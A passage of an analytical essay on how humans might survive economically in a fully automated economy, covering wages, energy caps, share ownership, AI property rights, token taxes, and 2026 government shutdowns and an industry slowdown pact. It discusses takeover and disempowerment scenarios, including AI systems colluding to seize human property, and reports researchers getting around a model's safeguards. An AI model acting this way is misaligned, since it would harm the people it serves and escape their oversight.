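| 0.1 cent | 5 cents | $438 | $2 | 4.6 watts | 46 kilowatts |

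An hour of work buys 20 watt-hours in every row, because an employer saves only that much electricity by hiring a person instead of using an AI system. A worker could earn one kilowatt of life support only by replacing an AI system that used at least 4.4 kilowatts. Wages would therefore be higher if AI were less efficient. People whose customers preferred a human, such as actors or priests, could also charge more.

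The example assumes that energy is scarcer than chips. At present chips are scarcer, so most of the revenue from AI pays for them, and electricity stays comparatively cheap. If an hour of AI work sold for a dollar and electricity cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's wages at that rate would buy a continuous supply of 4.6 kilowatts for a year, enough for a person to live on. Korinek and Suh expect the owners of computing power to earn very high returns until companies have built enough of it, which could take a long time.

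Electricity would not stay at $50 for long if companies could build more power plants, because each plant would be very profitable. The price would remain high only if something limited the supply, such as a shortage of sunny land or a legal cap on waste heat. A cap would protect the climate but would also make life support more expensive for anyone who had to buy energy on the open market.

Governments could prevent this by giving people the permits, and Shulman has suggested they might give people some of them. If governments capped energy use at 200 terawatts, ten times today's level, and divided it equally, each person would have the right to 25 kilowatts. Someone with no job and no shares could use 11 kilowatts to grow food and sell the other 14 to industry. The waste heat would eventually warm the planet by only about 0.3 °C.

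### Who would own the machines

Shareholders do much better than workers in this example, so a great deal depends on how many people own shares. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without people to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that could work without people would remove this correction, and inequality would then tend to grow as Piketty described.

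Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of investments, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

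People hold very different investments. Poorer Americans keep much of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Shares in companies would gain most, but the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. About 42 per cent of Americans own no shares.

Even 1 per cent could be worth a lot in a large enough economy. Americans now use about 3 terawatts. If that grew a hundredfold and shares gave a proportional claim on the energy, the 1 per cent held by the poorest half of the country would give 170 million people 3 terawatts, or about 18 kilowatts each. That is more than enough to grow their food indoors. But 18 kilowatts is an average, and a person without shares would have no claim.

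Poorer countries would find it harder to pay for protection. They have been catching up with rich ones partly because foreign equipment makes their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect that progress to slow or stop when workers are no longer needed. Owning minerals would help only a little, because natural resources earn about 5 per cent of the world's income. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's. South Asia is one of the regions where deadly heat would arrive first, and most of its people own little capital to pay for cooling.

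Families who did own shares would have to spend them carefully. Trammell and Patel point out that in an automated economy, a family that spent its fortune could almost never recover, because it couldn't earn another one by working. They suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people spend. Such a limit could block a purchase as large as a shelter. But a family that sold all its shares to build one would have no income left for repairs.

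Forecasts of who would own the capital vary widely. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that everyone would get equally good investment advice from AI, so today's shares of wealth would stay the same. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to pull further ahead, because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private and accept money only from large investors. A reply to their essay by a researcher behind *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people's share will fall to roughly zero, because new kinds of capital would appear too fast for ordinary investors to follow and AI systems would know more than people about which to buy.

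That last prediction requires AI systems to own property or to control it in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Dos Capital*, where he lists conditions that Trammell and Patel take for granted, including that people remain the main owners of capital and stay in control of their decisions, and that the world can still support human life. Their essay is good evidence about how an automated economy would divide wealth among human owners, but its assumptions exclude much of the danger in Critch's story.

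The models also treat land and energy very differently:

| Model | What happens to wages | Land and energy |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, main version | collapse at full automation | no scarce land; companies can build power plants without limit |
| Korinek and Suh, with a fixed resource | collapse even if some tasks remain for people | one resource in fixed supply, earning 10% of income in the simulation |
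| Restrepo | stop growing with the economy but stay above zero | energy counted as part of computing power, which grows without limit |
| Trammell and Patel | become a negligible share of income | natural resources earn about 5% of income for a long time, and eventually nearly all of it |

### Spending on survival without falling behind

Owning capital would protect people only if they could spend some of the income and still keep up with other owners. Christiano's example suggests that they could. In it, one owner reinvests 95 per cent of their income, while the average owner reinvests 99 per cent.

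If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold:

share kept = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) = 10,000^(−0.04) ≈ 0.69

The same formula gives the results for people who spend more:

| Income reinvested | Share of the economy kept | Growth in the owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | all of it | 10,000-fold |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
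| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |

Christiano's own estimate, a loss of about half, is closer to the truth if machines wear out quickly, because replacing them uses up part of what owners reinvest. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value each year. If machines earn 100 per cent a year before that loss, an owner who reinvests 99 per cent of their earnings doubles their wealth every year, and one who reinvests 95 per cent ends up losing 41 per cent of their share.

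Critch's worry about the early years has some force, because life support would use up a much larger part of a small economy. Feeding everyone on indoor crops and bacteria would need 27 to 71 terawatts. That would fit within 5 per cent of the world's energy only once total use reached 27 to 71 times today's, which would take about five to six years if energy use doubled every year.

People would probably not need to grow food indoors that soon if heat were the only problem. At 27 to 71 times today's energy use, waste heat would eventually warm the planet by about 1 to 2 °C, and most farms could still produce food. The greater early danger is that people lose their land or shares, or lose a war.

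### Would property rights last?

All of this assumes people keep what they own. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argued in episode 48 of AXRP (2026) that people probably would if AI systems could own property too. He proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and hold shares and land. These systems would then depend on secure property, and robbing people would make everyone's property less secure, including their own.

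Assadi compares people in this future with Alaskans. All the property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. He argues that they don't, mainly because the residents of every other state would fear being next. Investment would also suffer, since owners don't improve a restaurant that someone may soon confiscate. After the Bolsheviks seized land and factories in Russia, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

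The host, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans are useful and people in an automated economy would not be, so AI systems could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that AI systems would become obsolete too. If the strongest systems took human property, weaker ones would expect the same treatment when newer systems replaced them, so they would defend the property of people who no longer work. Filan suggested that AI systems might avoid obsolescence through upgrades, which would be much easier for software than for human brains.

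Assadi's argument is plausible for a world with many kinds of AI, none of them able to dominate the rest. It is weaker if the AIs can reliably agree on whom to exclude. European settlers in several colonies, for example, took land from the people who already lived there while keeping strict property rights among themselves. The Russian example is also less clear than it seems, because a civil war caused much of the damage.

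Salib and Goldstein defend similar rights for a different reason. They think people and AI systems would avoid fighting because both would gain more from years of trade. Their argument requires people to have something worth selling. A reader of the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that it depends on whether people can still produce some goods at an advantage. This argument is therefore less useful than Assadi's once people have nothing to sell.

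*Post-AGI Economics* describes most property as a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row means something only while someone with power enforces it. Defenders of lasting property rights reply that AI systems would enforce them, under laws that had developed from today's. Even so, people could lose their homes legally.

A land tax could become too expensive for people who own their homes or farms. Suppose a family owns a flat that could hold several hundred server racks, and the city taxes land according to what its most profitable user would pay. The family may be unable to afford the tax, even if they own the flat outright. The same could happen to a farmer whose field would earn more under solar panels. Older AI systems might oppose such a tax if they owned land, but they would have little reason to oppose one that fell mainly on homes and farms.

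Whether a land tax hurts people depends on who receives the money. The Earth has about 1.9 hectares of land per person. If governments taxed all land at its full rental value and paid the money out equally, each person would receive the average rent on 1.9 hectares, and many families would receive more than they paid. But if AI systems also received equal shares, and there were a thousand of them for every person, each person would receive the average rent on only 19 square metres.

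### Taxing AI to support people

Most governments raise much of their money by taxing work, and that source would shrink along with wages. According to a formula that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, take from earlier research, the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a fraction of total output, is:

(1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)]

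Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable amount of work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46 to 5 per cent of output as capital's share of income rises from 40 to 95 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose different taxes for different stages. While people still do most of the consuming, governments could tax what people buy. If AI systems later use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, taxes on human consumption would no longer raise enough, and governments could tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI systems to harvesting, in which taking more now leaves less to grow for later. The best tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. People who expected to need shelters within a few years would have good reason to tax more early on.

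Trammell and Patel favour a worldwide, progressive tax on capital, but they expect owners to move their investments to wherever taxes are lowest. If investors put all new money into a low-tax country, that country would accumulate twice as much capital as its rival in about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, and in less than a year if it earns 100 per cent. Robot factories could also operate at sea or in space, outside any country's borders. Albrecht warns that taxing capital too early would hurt workers, who still benefit from having more machines.

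Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel think taxing natural resources would raise too little to prevent extreme inequality, since only about 5 per cent of income comes from them. Keeping people alive would cost less than preventing that inequality. Growing everyone's food indoors would take less than 4 per cent of the energy in an economy that used a hundred times as much as today's. A tax that captured most of the income from land and minerals could plausibly pay for this food, if governments spent the money on it.

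Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a token tax. A token is a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, and companies already charge customers by the token. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax were 10 per cent, the AI company would pay the government 10 cents. The country where people use the AI would receive the money, even if the model ran on computers abroad. This would help poorer countries that have few data centres.

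AI companies could underreport the tokens they sell, so the proposal relies on the cloud companies that run the models to check. They would first compare a company's reports with its outputs and usage records. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that checking models that run on a company's own hardware is an unsolved problem. They also consider a tax on the number of calculations a computer performs. This would be as easy to audit, but they think it would be more likely to discourage innovation.

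A token tax might raise useful money while people were still the main customers for AI. It would raise much less in Critch's production web, where automated companies trade mostly among themselves, because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI services that one business sells to another. Those companies would pay almost nothing, while people would pay the tax on the little AI they could still afford. A tax on energy or land would be harder for the companies to avoid, at least on Earth, because every data centre needs both.

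## Whether governments and firms would put human survival first

A tax on energy or land could pay for life support, but only if a government chose to collect the tax and spend the money on life support. Governments could also restrain automated industry before anyone needed it. In 2021 Carl Shulman and Andrew Critch debated whether the most powerful governments would act in time.

### What the great powers could afford

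Shulman thought companies couldn't drift into killing everyone, because a few governments would be strong enough to stop them. The United States then produced over $20 trillion a year, or over $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, and China produced over $14 trillion. Shulman compared this with a world economy of more than $130 trillion, which would put these powers' share at about 42 per cent. His world figure appears to adjust for local prices while the others don't, so their real share was more than half. He added that AI and computing were even more concentrated.

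Shulman said such powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than extinction, and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If AI systems were honest enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, superhuman advisers would tell each government that an unregulated race could kill its own leaders along with everyone else. They would also help it detect and suppress any AI company that tried to overthrow it. So few governments would matter that they could plausibly reach a deal with one another, and they could give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He expected them to treat the danger like nuclear war, which threatened them directly, rather than like climate change, where much of the benefit of acting goes to strangers.

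A large lead would give the powers time to pressure a country that refuses to join. Suppose they own half of the world's industry and slow their growth to one doubling every two years, while that country keeps doubling every year. It would need about 11 years to catch up if it started with 1 per cent of the world's industry, but only two if it started with 25 per cent.

Critch asked Shulman whether he was ruling out a race between American and Chinese cultures to give up control of their AI, and how likely he thought one was. Critch thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that such a race would end in human extinction this century. He said his estimate had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists were discussing such dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate. Shulman gave no figure, but he accepted that the United States and China might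 wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers. He thought they probably wouldn't.

Both could be right, because Critch's 10 per cent includes futures in which AI systems turn out to be unreliable, while Shulman was mainly describing futures in which they work as their owners intend. Shulman's optimism also depends on three assumptions that Critch had reason to doubt: leaders would get honest advice, only a few powers would need to agree, and they would recognise the danger while they could still bargain.

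### Honest advice that is wrong

Another participant in the discussion described how honest AI advisers could still cause a disaster. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that have performed well at other tasks but are poor at judging how a rival will react. The systems recommend threatening rivals with automatic attack, and sincerely advise that this is the safest policy. Something triggers the attack, and the war moves too fast for anyone to step in.

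Shulman doubted that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that incompetent. He argued that an AI powerful enough to run a war should also be able to forecast one, so a catastrophe shouldn't come as a surprise. The other participant replied that governments have trusted overconfident generals before, and that leaders might not want to take back control in the middle of a war.

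AI advisers would probably be more reliable about environmental damage than about war. Waste heat follows from energy use by simple physics, so an honest system could warn of it years ahead. It would have more trouble predicting whether a rival would keep a promise to build fewer power plants, and a government that expected cheating might keep building.

Critch's worry about timing was that ruthlessly efficient businesses could expand too gradually to alarm leaders until it was too late to restrain them. Shulman's nuclear comparison is less useful here, because a missile attack is sudden and obvious, and stopping it would not threaten anyone's food supply.

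### How fast countries agreed to save the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for Shulman's view. Countries agreed on the treaty in September 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. They have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances it banned, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole over Antarctica among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual polar winds, according to *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). American government scientists say it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held the same concentration of ozone-destroying chemicals as in 2000. They expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to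 recover by the 2070s, more than 80 years after countries signed the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol was agreed quickly by diplomatic standards, but that pace would be slow in an economy that doubled every year. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and the treaty came into force about three years and eight months later, in January 1989. In that time, yearly doubling would multiply industry's energy use more than twelvefold, enough to raise the eventual warming from a noticeable 1 °C to a lethal 12 °C. The ozone negotiators also had a head start, because scientists had identified the chemical threat more than a decade earlier and countries had signed a framework convention in March 1985. Even then, the original treaty only required rich countries to halve their production of the main gases by the late 1990s, and it took later amendments to ban them.

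AI could draft treaties and check compliance much faster than diplomats did in the 1980s, when they negotiated limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. But those chemicals were a small part of the economy, and manufacturers could replace them in refrigerators and spray cans. A treaty against waste heat would have to limit energy use, and every competing firm and state would want more energy. AI could not remove this difference, which is the main one between the two problems. The Paris climate agreement is a closer match in this respect because it deals with energy, and it has worked less well than the ozone treaty.

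The ozone treaty has still helped with the climate, because countries could extend a working treaty to a related problem. Under a 2016 amendment, they are cutting back some of the gases that replaced ozone-depleting ones, which trap a lot of heat. WMO reported that 164 parties had ratified the amendment and that it should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

Even this successful treaty exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because the negotiators expected only 0.5 per cent to escape and production to decline. Down To Earth reports that an April 2026 study found this use had instead grown by 163 per cent since 2000 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Exemptions would be far more dangerous in a fast-growing economy. If a treaty froze automated industry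 but exempted an activity that made up 0.5 per cent of it and doubled every year, that activity would be as large as all the frozen industry in less than eight years.

### Paying to protect other people

Governments have been much less willing to pay for protection from climate damage. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what developing countries need for adaptation with what richer countries provide. Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* summarises the figures from its 2026 report:

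| | Billion dollars a year | Share of the need |
|---|---|---|
| Need by 2035, before inflation | 305 | |
| International public finance in 2024 | 28.2–31.7 | 9–10% |
| Need by 2035, after inflation | 420 | |
| International public finance in 2035, if countries triple it | 85–120 | 20–29% |
| The same, plus developing countries' own public spending | 154–189 | 37–45% |

The $305 billion comes to less than $50 a year for each person in those countries, or about 0.25% of the world's economic output. It leaves out most of what private companies would have to spend, perhaps another $260 billion a year.

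International funding for climate adaptation grew by only about $1 billion in 2024, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). UNEP's previous report, the *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025), put the need at 12 to 14 times the funding provided. The gap now looks smaller, but UNEP has also revised its estimates, so the change is not good evidence of progress.

Some of the money comes as loans that poor countries can hardly use. Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of the money was loans, about half of them on commercial terms, although many of the borrowers already struggle with debt. A separate fund for damage that nobody can prevent received requests for $2.8 billion in its first round but had $342 million to give. UNEP also examined 111 investments by climate funds and found that only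 15 had a strong adaptation purpose.

Shulman argued that leaders would act to save themselves. This record doesn't refute that, because most of the people who pay for adaptation in poor countries are not the people it protects. The record is better evidence about whether powerful countries would save most of the eight billion people alive today, and it is discouraging. Those countries have provided about a tenth of a modest sum while their economies were growing and their farms still worked.

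Good shelters could weaken Shulman's argument that leaders would restrain industry because otherwise they would die too. A single small nuclear plant could power indoor farms for 10,000 people, enough to include the members of a government and their families. Leaders with places in such a settlement would have less reason to slow industry for everyone else's benefit. They would still have some reason, since a sealed settlement needs spare parts from outside and its equipment can fail, but those risks would motivate them much less than certain death.

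### Data centres and their neighbours

Local governments already have to choose between AI companies and the people who live near their data centres. The sums and the dangers are small compared with those in Critch's story, and the residents can still vote, sue and complain to regulators.

In Richland Parish, Louisiana, Meta is building a data centre that will use 2.3 gigawatts, twice what New Orleans uses on its hottest days. *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* (Nolan, 2025), a hostile opinion piece, reports that the local electricity company is building three gas plants, expected to last 30 years, to supply the data centre. State regulators approved the plants in August 2025. Opponents had objected that Meta's contract covered only 15 years, so other customers might have to pay for the plants after that.

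Nolan writes that Elon Musk's company xAI powered its computers in Memphis, Tennessee, with dozens of gas turbines it had no permits for. Residents complained about the air pollution. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The company's computers were running long before the federal Environmental Protection Agency settled what the law required by ruling, in January 2026, that turbines of this kind need air permits even if a company treats them as temporary.

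Residents of Tucson, Arizona, had more success over water. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that was to draw on the desert city's water supply. But the developer switched to a cooling system that would use much less water and pursued the project outside the city limits.

Nolan argues that data centres give fossil fuel companies an excuse to keep expanding, and says that the electricity data centres use is about 48 per cent more carbon-intensive than the American average. The three disputes are limited evidence, because officials also had jobs, tax revenue and electricity bills to consider, but they suggest that people can win concessions while officials depend on their votes. In Tucson, opponents saved most of the water but didn't stop the project. Similarly, if one country banned a harmful factory, the owner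 might build a cleaner one or build the original design elsewhere.

### Switching off a model

The United States showed in 2026 that a government can make a leading American AI company withdraw its newest models within hours. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

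The government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform restricted cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Fable 5 became available again after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

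On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, although a presidential order of 2 June had said it created no licensing requirement. That order also called for a voluntary system for reviewing new models. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published the system and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

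This is good evidence for Shulman's claim that states are stronger than AI companies, because the government needed no new law and a large company obeyed the same day. But a model that runs on one company's computers is unusually easy to switch off. Fable 5's users could go to a competitor for 19 days, but people couldn't go that long without food if a government shut down the automated industry that produced it. The power to intervene also helps only if officials use it to protect people. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, warns that a president could use secret approvals to punish enemies or favour a company in which his family had invested.

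Chinese developers meanwhile kept releasing models that no American order could withdraw. In mid-June, Z.ai published one that anyone could download and run. Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to make it downloadable too. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts the gap between the two countries' models at months, not years. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once they publish them. He thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

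Shulman said that his argument could fail if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. Downloadable models make it more likely that small firms and countries will catch up in software. Heavy industry is harder to spread, because anyone who copies a model still needs chips, power plants and robots before they can heat the planet. Governments can see power plants by satellite, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Restricting automated industry may therefore require fewer parties to agree than restricting AI models would.

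### An agreement to slow down

Critch gave antitrust law as one reason company boards might fail to agree to slow down together. AI companies came close to testing this on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for the sake of safety. He thought large groups of AI agents outside anyone's control might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

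Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, accusing the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. But in July, senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If those employees are right, the plaintiffs would allow companies to slow down only alone, which is the hardest way for them to do it.

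Critch's concern was realistic, since someone sued over even a loose public understanding in less than a week. The lawsuit doesn't show that antitrust law forbids such agreements, because a complaint contains only one side's claims. The companies didn't treat the law as an absolute barrier. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work could begin without one. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't oppose the companies asking for an exemption or for regulation. The government could therefore remove much of the legal obstacle if it wanted to.

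President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and said strong rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). Three months earlier, his administration had forced offline two models that it considered a security threat, but it was not willing to slow the whole industry while America was competing with China.

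His response also bears on Shulman's assumption about honest advisers. A great power's leader was warned of a serious danger by some of the people who know most about AI, and he suspected their motives. He had some reason to, because established companies can profit from rules that keep out competitors. Leaders might also suspect an AI adviser built by one of those companies, even if it told the truth. They might trust a warning more if several systems from rival countries gave it independently, and a deal would need those countries anyway. An American waiver would let four companies negotiate with one another, but Moonshot and Z.ai could continue at full speed unless China's government joined.
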